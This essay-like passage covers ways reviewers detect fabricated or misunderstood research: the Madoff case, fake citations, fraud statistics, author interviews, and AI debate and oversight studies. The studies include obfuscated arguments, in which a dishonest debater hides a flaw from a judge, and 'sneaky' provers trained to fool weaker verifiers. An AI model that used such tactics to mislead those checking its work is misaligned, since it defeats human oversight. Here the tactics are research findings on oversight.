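Investment returns can also be too smooth. Bernard Madoff told clients that he bought shares in large American companies and used options (contracts to buy or sell at a fixed price) to limit both losses and gains. In 2000 Harry Markopolos, an analyst at a Boston firm that wanted to match Madoff's results, began warning the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the returns could not be genuine. In a 2005 memo he pointed out that a fund investing through Madoff had lost money in only seven of 174 months, while the stock market had fallen in about a third of them. Options could reduce the losses from those falls, but they could not make nearly all of them disappear.

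Smooth returns sometimes have an innocent explanation. Funds that own buildings or private loans report steady values because appraisers seldom revise them. Madoff couldn't use this excuse, because the shares he claimed to own had market prices every day. Markopolos considered whether Madoff was making real profits by illegally trading ahead of his brokerage customers, but he thought it much more likely that Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, paying old investors with new investors' money.

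Markopolos also checked Madoff's story against the options market, where too few of the relevant options existed to protect the amount of money that Madoff managed. SEC staff questioned Madoff but did not properly confirm his trades with the firms that would have been on the other side or held the shares. The scheme lasted until December 2008, when clients, whose statements showed about $65 billion, asked for more money than he had.

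### Did the event happen, and does the source exist?

Checking a paper against external facts can expose fabrication even when its numbers are entirely consistent. The economic historian Mark Koyama described such a paper in *The New Age of Academic Fraud* (September 2026). The journal *Explorations in Economic History* had received a study of whether textile factories increased support for the radical left in the Ottoman elections of 1918. The research question and statistical method looked reasonable, and Koyama was about to send the paper to referees when he wondered whether the Ottoman Empire had held elections in 1918, which it had not.

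Anthropic's Claude helped Koyama work out that the author had taken a 2025 paper on the Russian election of 1917, rewritten the text and kept the results. The regressions controlled for each district's distance to Petrograd and Moscow, and a map placed part of the supposed Ottoman territory at 62.5 degrees north, far north of Turkey. GRIM, Carlisle's test and Benford's law would have helped little, because the numbers came from a genuine study. Koyama thinks the paper might also have passed a simple plagiarism check.

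The paper's references were also odd, because almost all of them were real, recent papers on unrelated subjects. They would have passed a check that only confirmed the cited papers exist, so a reviewer also has to check whether they support the claims they are cited for.

Even the simpler check is uncommon. GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text, scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and found 100 fabricated citations in 53 of them. Three to five reviewers had read each paper. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the citations by what was wrong with them:

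| Main fault | Citations | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Everything invented | 66 | Search for the title |
| Real and false details mixed | 27 | Compare authors, title, venue and year with one source |
| Working link to a different paper | 4 | Open the link and compare titles |
| Unfilled template, such as "Firstname Lastname" | 2 | Read the reference list |
| Plausible title that doesn't exist | 1 | Search for the title |

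Another 29 citations had a different main fault but also included a misleading link or identifier. Clicking on a link is therefore a poor test unless the reviewer also reads what it opens.

GPTZero's staff confirmed each case by hand, but Ansari gives no figures for how many fabricated citations the scan missed or how many genuine ones it flagged. The scan would also have missed citations to real sources that don't say what the author claims. The 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned, are a minimum.

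A false citation is weaker evidence against a paper's results than an election that never took place. Of the 53 papers, 49 had only one or two false citations, and Ansari could not tell whether their authors had cheated or had failed to check an AI system's output. At least one false reference had already appeared in an earlier preprint by other researchers. An invented reference shows that nobody checked that line, which is a reason to check others. The invention matters much more when the argument depends on the missing source, as it did in the hollow geometry proof from the June First Proof round.

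### Hit rates and false alarms

Few studies have measured how well these tests separate fabricated from genuine work. *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?* (Crone, 2025) compared 70 psychology papers retracted for fabrication or falsification with 366 similar papers. *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* counted contradictions and arithmetic errors in 50 retracted and 50 unretracted trial reports. The last column of the table gives each flag's likelihood ratio in favour of something being wrong.

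| Flag | Suspect work flagged | Other work flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible mean under GRIM, per mean (Crone) | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.3 |
| Three or more discrepancies (*Frequency of discrepancies*) | 70% | 34% | 2.1 |
| Carlisle's test, most extreme tenth of results, published trials | 43% | 15% | 2.8 |
| Carlisle's test, below 1 in 10,000, published trials | 11% | 1.6% | 6.8 |
| Carlisle's test, below 1 in 100, submitted trials (Carlisle) | 16% | 3% | 5.7 |

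The figures for published trials come from *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (2017), in which Carlisle compared 72 retracted trials with 5,015 others. They probably overstate the test's accuracy, because journals had retracted some of those trials after similar calculations. Seven of the eight retracted trials below the strictest threshold were by Fujii and colleagues. However, some of the unretracted trials may also be fraudulent, which would make the figures understate the test's accuracy. If 5% of trials were fabricated, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 6.8 would raise the probability that a trial was fabricated to only about 26%.

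GRIM did little better than chance in Crone's comparison. Crone often had to infer the size of each group, which may have blurred a real difference. A poor result is also to be expected because a fabricator who fills in a whole spreadsheet and lets software calculate the averages will always pass. The retracted papers even had fewer misreported P values than the others (5.9% against 9.3%).

Unusually large effects were more informative. The median effect was 0.95 standard deviations in the retracted papers and 0.57 in the others, and 19 of the 36 retracted papers that Crone could test had significantly larger effects than similar work. *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* (2019) reached a similar conclusion by asking researchers to fabricate results and comparing these with genuine ones. Effect sizes, variances and the correlations between variables distinguished fabricated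 from genuine results fairly well or better, while digit analysis did no better than chance. But effect size is harder to interpret in unfamiliar work, because a real breakthrough may also produce a very large effect.

Skewed measurements, such as length of hospital stay, can make honest trials look fabricated. In Barnett's simulations, a standard test of whether P values spread evenly wrongly flagged 43.8% of honest trials with such measurements, while Barnett's own model flagged only 1.2%. The model flagged 84.4% of the trials in which he had made the groups too different, but only 16% of those in which he had made them too alike by copying half of the figures from one group to the other. A reviewer who uses the model to avoid false accusations will therefore miss most fabrication of the second kind.

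### Fabricators who know the tests

All of these methods are public, so a fabricator can run them on invented data before submitting it. Software that draws patients from a realistic distribution and assigns them to groups at random will produce data that pass Carlisle's test as often as a real trial's would. In 2023, eye surgeons in Italy had GPT-4 generate data for a trial that never took place, but statisticians still found crude traces of fabrication, such as too many ages ending in 7 or 8 and no correlation between patients' eyesight measurements before and after surgery. An author who knows about those traces can ask a model to write a simulation that avoids them.

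Fabricated images are also hard to spot. Yesil Science's *Generative AI Forgeries Fool Experts and Automated Detectors* (2026) reports a study that used a generative model to alter laboratory images of proteins and tumours so that they showed a false effect of treatment. Twenty-four reviewers with doctoral-level expertise judged a set of 104 images and were right 50.5% of the time, about as often as by guessing. The best commercial detector did better, with an AUC of 0.79, where guessing would score 0.5. The study used only one generative model, and detectors may perform differently on images from others.

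Records that someone else holds are harder to fake than anything in the submission. An author who invents a trade, a patient or an election would also need a matching entry at the clearing house, the hospital or the archive. A reviewer who can't trust the data can ask which third party would have seen the event and contact them directly.

Passing the tests is only weak evidence that data is sound. In Carlisle's sample of submitted trials, 84% of those with false data passed the baseline test, compared with 97% of the rest. A reviewer who gave the data a 50% chance of being sound should raise that to only 54% after a pass. Sound data can also lead to a wrong conclusion. The LK-99 researchers measured a real drop in resistance in real samples, so their data could have passed every one of these tests, but the material was not a superconductor.

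## Questioning the author and hearing a critic

Statistical tests and reference checks need only the submission. If the author is available, a reviewer can also ask them questions. If the reviewer can't judge the answers, it may help to hear from a critic, a second person or AI system whose job is to find faults.

### Demeanour and checkable detail

People are only slightly better than chance at telling from someone's behaviour whether that person is lying. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 people who judged this in real time without training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time. They believed 61% of the true statements and 53% of the lies, so being believed has a likelihood ratio of 0.61 divided by 0.53, or 1.15. If a statement has a 50% chance of being true, learning that someone believed it should raise that chance to only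 about 54%.

Demeanour can also mislead reviewers about honest authors. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) reports that people strongly associate deception with an impression of incompetence, with a correlation of 0.59. A nervous student with a correct unfamiliar solution could easily seem incompetent. The same analysis concludes that teaching people which cues to watch for helps less than making liars and truth-tellers behave more differently.

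One way to do that is to ask for details that someone could check. Liars want to give plenty of detail because it makes an account more believable, but they fear that an investigator will check it. *Verbal Lie Detection* describes the expected compromise, an account full of details that nobody can verify. The resulting method, which psychologists call the verifiability approach, counts checkable details, such as activities with named people or ones that left a phone record or a receipt.

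Across 14 studies, liars gave fewer checkable details than truth-tellers, by 0.42 standard deviations. If the counts follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen true account will contain more checkable details than a randomly chosen lie about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The difference grows when the interviewer asks for such details, because truth-tellers have more of them to add.

*Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach* (Ribatti, Lanciano and Curci, 2026) tested such a request on 410 people, who each wrote an email asking a doctor for a sick note. Half had had COVID-19 and described it honestly, and the other half had not and made up their accounts. About half of each group first read a warning that someone might verify their details.

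| | Honest | Faking |
|---|---|---|
| No warning: checkable details | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| No warning: share of all details | 27% | 28% |
| Warning: checkable details | 11.0 | 2.3 |
| Warning: share of all details | 48% | 18% |

The share of checkable details distinguished honest people from fakers only after the warning. With the warning, the two groups' counts differed by about four standard deviations. That is roughly ten times the usual effect in earlier work, so the result needs replication. Nobody verified the details, and the researchers recruited the first 200 participants from their acquaintances. Ribatti and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which fakers responded to a warning by inventing checkable details.

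Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, do not consider the approach ready for police work. Most of the studies were too small, the method's inventors co-wrote many of those with the largest effects, and nobody had yet shown that it works in the field. They also discuss an analysis of 28 comparisons, which found a smaller effect when participants had an incentive to appear credible, as authors under review nearly always do.

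A reviewer can check details instead of counting them. Brennen and Magnussen recommend letting a person give a free account, then introducing independent evidence late and gradually, so that a liar may contradict it before knowing it exists. A reviewer could ask how an experiment was run before mentioning what is in the log files. If the answer contradicts the logs, at least one of them is wrong, regardless of the author's manner.

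The verifiability approach assumes that the author knows the claim is false and worries about being caught. Someone who sincerely believes a faulty proof will give every detail a reviewer asks for. Language models don't reliably avoid checkable falsehoods either, as the invented citations in the NeurIPS papers showed. So checkable details in an AI-written submission are weak evidence until someone checks them.

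### Seven interviews at a machine-learning journal

In August 2026 Nihar Shah, an editor-in-chief of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), invited authors to discuss their papers with him. The invitations covered ten papers, all due for desk rejection, in which an editor turns a paper down without sending it to referees. *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes in detail what followed.

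One author withdrew his or her paper, another was too busy to talk, and a third booked a meeting but did not appear. Shah met the other seven papers' authors, who ranged from undergraduates to a university faculty member. He asked basic questions about the problem, notation and claimed results, then more detailed ones about particular formulas and experimental choices.

Three papers' authors could not answer the basic questions. Two seemed to have almost no understanding of what they had submitted, and the third could not find where the paper supported several claims in its abstract. Three more papers' authors could explain the general idea but struggled with technical details. Only one paper's author answered everything, but Shah had found a major error in one of that paper's main claims, and the author then acknowledged it. TMLR rejected that paper but allowed a corrected version, an option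 it did not give the other nine.

Shah picked the papers informally from submissions that editors already meant to reject, so the trial can't show how many TMLR authors fail to understand their papers. It also included no interviews about stronger papers, so it can't show how well the questions separate good work from bad. Shah also knew when he judged the answers that the papers were likely to be rejected.

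The conversations did reveal information that the papers had not. While explaining the analysis, one author unintentionally fully described p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Readers could not see this in a paper that reports only the final analysis. Written questions might have revealed less. Two authors who failed the basic questions later sent written answers, and Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, rated both sets of answers as entirely AI-generated.

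The interviews took Shah 20 to 25 hours for eight papers, or about three hours each, even with a language model to help him read them. TMLR was rejecting about 53% of submissions without review by then, up from 6% in 2023.

### An automated exam

Shah and three colleagues have built a substitute that needs fewer resources. *greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervised exam in which a language model writes questions about a paper and grades the author's answers. Some questions ask for the reason behind a choice that the paper doesn't explain, such as why a survey presented its scenarios in a fixed order. Others ask about background concepts or when the method would fail. A multiple-choice part asks which of several statements matches the paper.

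Payan and colleagues tested it on 31 researchers, mostly PhD students. Each answered eight questions about a paper of their own and eight about an unfamiliar paper they had received the day before. Mean scores were 49.7 out of 100 on their own papers and 27.2 on the unfamiliar ones, and the AUC was 0.90 (guessing would give 0.5). The multiple-choice questions contributed almost nothing (AUC 0.595), because participants could search the paper for the answer. Excluding these questions raised the AUC to 0.934, though Payan and colleagues calculated this after seeing the results.

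Participants thought that questions about small details gave the best evidence of understanding, even when those details hardly mattered to the conclusions. As Spence's condition would predict, a person who made a minor decision can usually explain it easily, while anyone else has to reconstruct the reason. One participant had an AI system explain the unfamiliar paper beforehand and still scored 1.3 on it, against 51 on their own paper. Another, who knew the field, prepared for five minutes and scored 50.6 on the unfamiliar paper, close to the 53.1 on their own paper.

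Participants didn't know the purpose of the test and lost nothing by doing badly, whereas an author whose publication depends on the exam could study an AI-written paper for a week. Payan and colleagues would welcome some of this studying, since the author would at least learn what the paper contains, but it would make the exam worse at identifying who did the work.

The test also fails some genuine authors. Payan and colleagues report a best false-positive rate of around 20%, which they blame more on the rigid grading than on the questions. One participant, told that an answer about their own invention was wrong, protested, "I made this up myself". Three people scored lower on their own paper than on the unfamiliar one, and three received questions that only a co-author could have answered.

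Suppose the exam flags 90% of authors who don't understand their papers and 20% of those who do. If 100 authors in a group of 1,000 don't understand their papers, the exam flags 90 of them, along with 180 of the 900 who do. Two-thirds of the flagged authors would therefore understand their papers. A smaller share of the flags would be wrong in a group like Shah's, where failure to understand was common.

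TMLR intends to use the system from January 2027. According to its *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026), editors will ask some papers' authors to take the automated interview before full review. Payan and colleagues advise against treating a failed exam as proof of a violation, and many of their participants wanted a human to check the grades.

### A video with every paper

STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, requires each submission to its 2027 meeting to include a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one visible human author explains the results and the ideas behind the proofs. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says the reason is that AI tools let people make progress on important problems without understanding them, and such authors would give poor talks. Other new rules limit each author to five submissions, remove anonymity and make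 all submissions public, partly so that reviewers can use language models without breaching confidentiality.

Even with the limits, STOC's public list shows 1,665 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years. The organisers had expected between 1,200 and 1,600.

A recorded talk takes reviewers less time than an interview, but they can't ask follow-up questions, and an author can rehearse or read from a script. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI help with slides and editing, but not an AI-generated presenter. Reviewers need not watch the videos. Those who do may reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits. However, the policy document describes the paper as the main thing reviewers evaluate.

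This rule will probably lead STOC to reject some papers whose theorems are true. But STOC is also choosing speakers for a meeting, and an author who can't explain a theorem is a bad choice of speaker even if the proof is correct. The conference will announce its decisions on 1 February 2027, so there are no results yet on how reviewers used the videos.

### Understanding the work and being right

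An author can understand a solution that fails, like the one who answered all of Shah's questions, and a knowledgeable author can fabricate data. Someone may also submit a correct AI-written proof without being able to explain any of it. Payan and colleagues state that their exam measures whether an author can check the work, which doesn't establish that the author checked it or that it is correct.

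A journal may fairly insist that somebody take responsibility for what it publishes, and it may turn down a paper that its author can't explain. But a company deciding whether to use a new algorithm mainly needs to know whether it works.

A fluent explanation is even weaker evidence of correctness when the author is an AI system. Models can produce persuasive reasons for false claims, and a model that misuses a theorem in a proof may misuse it again when a reviewer asks about that step. It is more useful to ask for something the reviewer can check, such as a small numerical case worked through or the exact conditions of a cited theorem.

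Reviewers can also ask an AI author the same question in separate sessions, so that it can't see its earlier answer. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong. The reviewer learns less from agreement, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

### Two advocates and a judge

A reviewer who can't tell which questions to ask may get help from an opponent of the author. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed this for AI systems in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two systems argue for different answers to a question, each replies to the other, and a judge who knows less than either picks a winner. Training rewards the systems for winning. The three researchers hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie, which would make honesty the best strategy.

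A critic of the faulty heat-equation proof, for example, could have pointed a non-specialist to the step where the cited theorem was too weak. The non-specialist would still have had to understand the objection, but could have looked up one theorem instead of checking the whole argument.

Irving and colleagues made the general idea precise with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. In their analogy, the judge can do only a modest amount of work, in time that grows as a polynomial in the length of the question. With one adviser, such a judge can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check once someone supplies them. With two perfect debaters, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger. PSPACE includes questions such as which player can force a win from a given position in certain board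 games on boards of any size.

No judge could examine every possible line of play in a complex game. In a debate, one side makes a move, the other gives its best reply, and the judge only has to check who won that single line of play. If both sides play perfectly, that line is enough. Similarly, for a long proof, the critic chooses a step to dispute, the author breaks it into smaller steps, and they continue until the dispute is about something the judge can check.

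### What debate experiments found

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. The experimenters usually assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, to simulate an adviser who can't be trusted. This makes consultancy a weak baseline, because advice that is wrong half the time carries no information about the answer until the judge examines the arguments.

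Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate with questions about long stories that only the debaters could read. Each debater defended one of two answers and could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time with debates and 60% without any help. Weaker language models, acting as judges, chose correctly 76% of the time with debates and 48% without help. Both kinds of judge did worse with a single adviser than with a debate.

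If 88% accuracy applied equally to correct and incorrect answers, a favourable verdict would have a likelihood ratio of about 7. That would raise a 10% chance that a submission is correct to 45%, so even a debate this accurate would leave a reviewer undecided about many unfamiliar submissions.

Khan and colleagues also found that optimising the debaters to be more persuasive made judges more accurate. By contrast, in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, training a single author for approval increased false acceptances. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study with human debaters, suggests that having an opponent explains the difference. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. Comparing human debaters with less skilled AI ones also suggested that greater skill improved the results of debate but worsened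 those of consultancy.

Judges in these studies lacked information that the debaters could quote to them, whereas a reviewer of an unfamiliar proof usually has the whole text but can't follow it. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) covered both situations in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, in which weaker models judged stronger ones on nine tasks, including reading, mathematics, programming and logic.

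Kenton and colleagues found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task when the adviser's answer was assigned at random. Debate also helped more than letting the judge answer alone on the reading tasks where only the debaters had the text, but results on the other tasks were mixed. When the adviser could choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use AI systems, judges still accepted wrong answers less often after debates than after consultancies. Stronger debaters improved the judges' accuracy, but by less than in earlier studies.

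The results on tasks without an information gap are more relevant to review, and they are discouraging. A judge who can't assess a mathematical step may not be able to assess an objection to it either. A skilled argument for the wrong answer could then mislead the judge as much as one for the right answer helps.

Researchers have since tested debate in harder settings. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) had people with mainstream or sceptical views judge claims about subjects such as COVID-19. Their judgements were up to about ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with a single adviser. This evidence is useful because the judges started with strong opinions, as a reviewer facing a surprising claim may.

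Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 Elo points stronger than its overseer. Elo is the rating scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point advantage should score about 91%. The estimates assumed help from a chain of intermediate models, each overseeing a slightly stronger one. The estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for three other games, one of which involved finding a backdoor hidden in code. The estimates were lower for even stronger systems.

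The debaters' confidence does not help a judge. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), models' average stated confidence that they would win rose from about 73% at the start of a debate to about 83% by the end, although only one side of each debate could win.

A reviewer who adds a critic should also let the author reply. A critic told to find a fault will object to a correct solution too, and a reviewer who hears only the critic is like a judge with a single adviser. The author's reply can show that an objection is irrelevant, as the usual complaint about Heegner's class-number proof was.

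### Flaws that nobody can locate

Debate relies on the critic being able to point to the fault. *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, 2020), written after experiments with human debaters at OpenAI, describes one way this can fail. A dishonest debater can build an argument with so many steps that nobody, including the debater, knows which one is wrong. The critic may be sure that the conclusion is false but still be unable to show the judge why.

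Factoring gives a clear example. Fast tests can show that a number with 600 digits is not prime without finding any of its factors, and for some numbers of that size no known method can find a factor in a reasonable time. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime. The debater divides the possible factors into a thousand ranges and asserts, for each range, that it contains no factor. At least one assertion is false, but the critic doesn't know which. If exactly one is false, a critic who picks a range at random will pick a true assertion 99.9% of the time and lose the debate. (In this example a judge who trusted the fast test could settle the matter, but most disputed claims have no such test.)

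The critic could say that the argument is probably wrong somewhere, but a dishonest critic could say the same about a correct proof of a thousand steps. A judge with no other way to tell the two arguments apart will wrongly reject long correct proofs if they accept this objection, and wrongly accept obfuscated arguments if they dismiss it. Training for approval may also lead authors to produce obfuscated arguments without any plan to deceive, as seems to have happened with the tangled programs in Wen's experiment.

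The theoretical results for debate avoided this problem by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power, who would find the factor. Real critics have limits, and the problem appears when finding a flaw takes much more work than creating one.

### Estimating instead of refuting

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras (2025) proposed a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true and doesn't have to name the false one. The prover then picks one of these estimates and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim in the same way until it reaches something the judge can check.

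A simplified version of the factoring example shows why this helps. The estimator knows that one of the thousand assertions is false but not which, so it gives each a probability of 99.9%. Suppose the prover challenges an estimate as too low and is scored by the difference between the estimate and the truth. If the assertion is true, the prover gains 0.001, and if it is false, the prover loses 0.999. A prover who doesn't know where the flaw is can expect to gain:

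0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0

The prover can't benefit from a flaw that it can't find. The estimates add up to one expected error among the thousand assertions, which is enough to stop the judge from accepting that the number is prime.

A dishonest estimator might try the same tactic against a correct proof by giving each of a thousand true steps a 99.9% probability. If the judge treats the steps as independent, the proof would then seem to have only a 37% chance of being right. An honest prover could challenge any one estimate but would gain only 0.001. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume stability, which roughly means that small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion much. Under this and related assumptions, they prove that an honest debater can win without far more computation than a dishonest one.

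This assumption is hard to satisfy in mathematics, where one false step can invalidate a proof. A long proof is stable only if the procedure can penalise very small errors in the estimates, or if the author can reorganise the argument so that less depends on each step. An argument with several independent lines of evidence is easier to make stable. The theorem is about idealised debaters and doesn't show that current models trained this way would behave as it requires.

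The proposal suggests a method that human reviewers can use now. A critic who can't name a faulty step can still say how likely each part of an argument is to fail, and the author can then add support for the weakest parts. If the author can't restructure the argument to survive small doubts about many steps, the reviewer has a reason to withhold approval.

### Training authors to be checkable

Another approach is to train the author to write solutions that a weaker reviewer can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this with primary-school mathematics problems. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They then trained a larger model to write solutions that the verifier would accept, rewarding it for correct ones in a "helpful" role and incorrect ones in a "sneaky"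 role. They repeated the cycle several times, so that each new verifier learned from the latest sneaky solutions.

During training, the helpful solutions became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People checking solutions under time pressure also became better at judging the helpful ones, although the training had used no human judgements of clarity. Training only for correct answers had made solutions harder to check. Similarly, Wen and colleagues found that models trained for correctness explained their answers to reading questions poorly.

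The main difference from ordinary training for approval is that the verifier is retrained. Kirchner's verifiers were trained on the weaknesses the sneaky author had exposed, while Wen's reward models stayed fixed as the author learned their weaknesses.

The method has drawbacks. The helpful author solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct. People also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions as training went on, so the method produces a more effective deceiver along with a clearer author. A reviewer who receives a clear, well-organised solution from such a system needs to know which role it was playing. Training also requires problems with known answers, which nobody has for the research problems where reviewers most need help. These experiments don't settle whether clarity learned on easy problems carries over to hard ones.

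Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day (2025) extended the idea in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, where the verifier can question one or more provers over several rounds. They tested such protocols on checking code and on a small problem about networks of points and lines. In the network problem, a prover claims that two networks have different structures, and the verifier can't tell whether one is just the other with its points relabelled. In a well-known solution from complexity theory, the verifier secretly picks one network at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which of the two it was.

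If the networks differ, a capable prover can answer correctly every time. If they have the same structure, the shuffled copy contains no clue to which network it came from, so even the most capable prover can only guess. Each correct answer has a likelihood ratio of 2, and ten in a row have a ratio of 1,024, however the prover phrases them. The verifier doesn't need to understand how the prover finds the answers. In ordinary review, it is hard to find questions like this, which an author with a false claim cannot answer by being clever or well prepared.

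## AI systems as reviewers

A reviewer who can't judge a submission alone may turn to an AI system, which can read a long proof in minutes. Proofs are also the easiest place to test whether such systems catch what people miss, because experts can grade a proof directly and compare their marks with the system's, whereas testing a forecast that a finding will replicate requires a new experiment. Human graders make mistakes too, so comparing marks measures agreement with experts, which can differ from correctness.

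### Average scores and single proofs

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProofAutoGrader, which gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a problem, a candidate proof, a reference solution and grading guidelines. The researchers tested it on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The grader and human experts both marked proofs by 14 public models from 0 to 7. Their average marks for each model had a correlation of 0.96 on the 30 basic problems and 0.93 on the 30 advanced ones. On 170 internal systems, the correlation was 0.87.

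These correlations show that the grader can rank models, but they are much weaker evidence that it marks single proofs accurately, because each average covers 30 problems and errors in opposite directions cancel. On the basic problems, the experts' averages ranged from about 0.8 to 6.2 points, with a standard deviation of about 1.6. If the grader's mark for a single proof had a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, which is large on this scale, averaging over 30 proofs would shrink that to 2/√30, or 0.37 points, and the correlation would still be about 0.98. Adding the same amount to every model's average wouldn't lower the correlation.

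Luong and colleagues also tested models on 1,000 individual proofs, split by human grade into four roughly equal groups: correct, almost correct, partial and incorrect. The best model, OpenAI's o3, chose the right group 54% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Unlike ProofAutoGrader, the models in this test had no reference solution or guidelines, so averaging doesn't explain the whole difference between the two results.

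### Grading without an answer key

A reviewer of an unfamiliar solution seldom has a reference solution to compare it with. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had experts grade 435 AI-written proofs of competition problems, then gave AI graders different amounts of help. With neither a reference solution nor a marking scheme (a list of the steps that earn points), a grader using o3 marked weak proofs about 1.7 points too high. The marking scheme helped more than the reference solution did.

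Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, found a similar gap with newer models. They planted errors in solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 graded solutions. Their measure of agreement is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and it penalises large differences most. Two human experts agreed at 0.76. None of the AI models reached 0.70 even with a reference and a marking scheme, and without them the best scored 0.53. Six problems is a small sample, and the gap may have changed now that stronger models have appeared.

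### Failing proofs that AI graders approve

The best system that Ma and colleagues built, ProofGrader, runs o3 five times with a reference and a marking scheme and takes the median mark. Its average error was just under one point. Its larger mistakes included giving credit for sophisticated frameworks, such as custom transformations, even when the central claims were false, and treating fatal errors as minor gaps in justification. An elaborate framework can also be a misleading surface cue for AI reviewers, as it can for human ones.

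Graders also made their largest errors on proofs by their own model family. A single run of the o3 grader was off by an average of 1.12 points on o3's proofs, compared with 0.78 on Gemini's and 0.99 on DeepSeek-R1's. Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 marked their own proofs too high, by an average of 1.42 and 0.99 points, but o3 marked its own 0.37 points too low, so favouritism alone doesn't explain the errors.

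University-level proofs give a more direct estimate of false acceptances. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading five models' proofs for 272 problems. They passed 67.7% of the proofs. Seven AI judges, including the three below, then graded the same proofs. For GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, the share of sound proofs passed is calculated from the judge's overall pass rate.

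| AI judge | Failing proofs passed | Sound proofs passed | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 38.0% | 91% | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.6% | 88% | 2.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.8% | 98% | 1.3 |

GPT-5.2 Pro was the strongest judge, but if a proof had a 50% chance of being sound, the model's approval would raise that chance to only 71%. Its rejection would lower the chance to about 12%, so a reviewer could learn considerably more from its rejection than from its approval. When Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric, its agreement with the experts barely changed. Unlike Ma and colleagues, they found almost no tendency for judges to favour their own model family.

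Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, identified two common ways AI judges miss errors. A judge may repeat the flawed reasoning and accept it, or it may supply a missing argument itself and pass the proof as though the author had included that argument. One of their prompts makes use of the second tendency by asking the judge to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was substantial.

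### Correct proofs that AI graders reject

Making a judge stricter doesn't solve the problem. Naik and colleagues found that when a prompt required step-by-step checks, most models accepted almost no incorrect proofs but also rejected many correct ones. They suggest that a judge working step by step may miss how the whole argument resolves an apparent problem in one step.

AI judges seem particularly likely to be too harsh on correct proofs that are unfamiliar. Luong and colleagues found that ProofAutoGrader was sometimes too harsh on unconventional but correct solutions, and Ma and colleagues found that ProofGrader sometimes required a justification for every small step. In Gonzalez's comparison, several judges were too harsh in complex analysis, where experts accept standard steps without a full derivation, but too lenient in combinatorics. At research level, *LemmaBench* (2026) reports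 that an AI judge rejected proofs over imprecisions that people would consider insignificant. Despite this strictness, experts confirmed only 67–83% of the proofs it passed, based on 44 proofs.

A reference solution can cause false rejections too. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* three times. An AI judge compared the results with the proofs in Thomas Heath's English translation and flagged 29 errors. Two experts upheld 26 of these and overturned three, which concerned two propositions about square numbers. The judge had marked those proofs incomplete because they left out cubes, which Heath's proofs cover but the propositions do not require.

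Having 26 of 29 upheld is a good result, probably partly because the judge was instructed to presume that a proof was valid and to report an error only after fully documenting the specific defect. The study gives less information about errors the judge missed. The experts checked 18 of the 371 proofs that took a different route from Heath's and found nothing wrong, but a sample that small is compatible with up to about 15% of such proofs being faulty.

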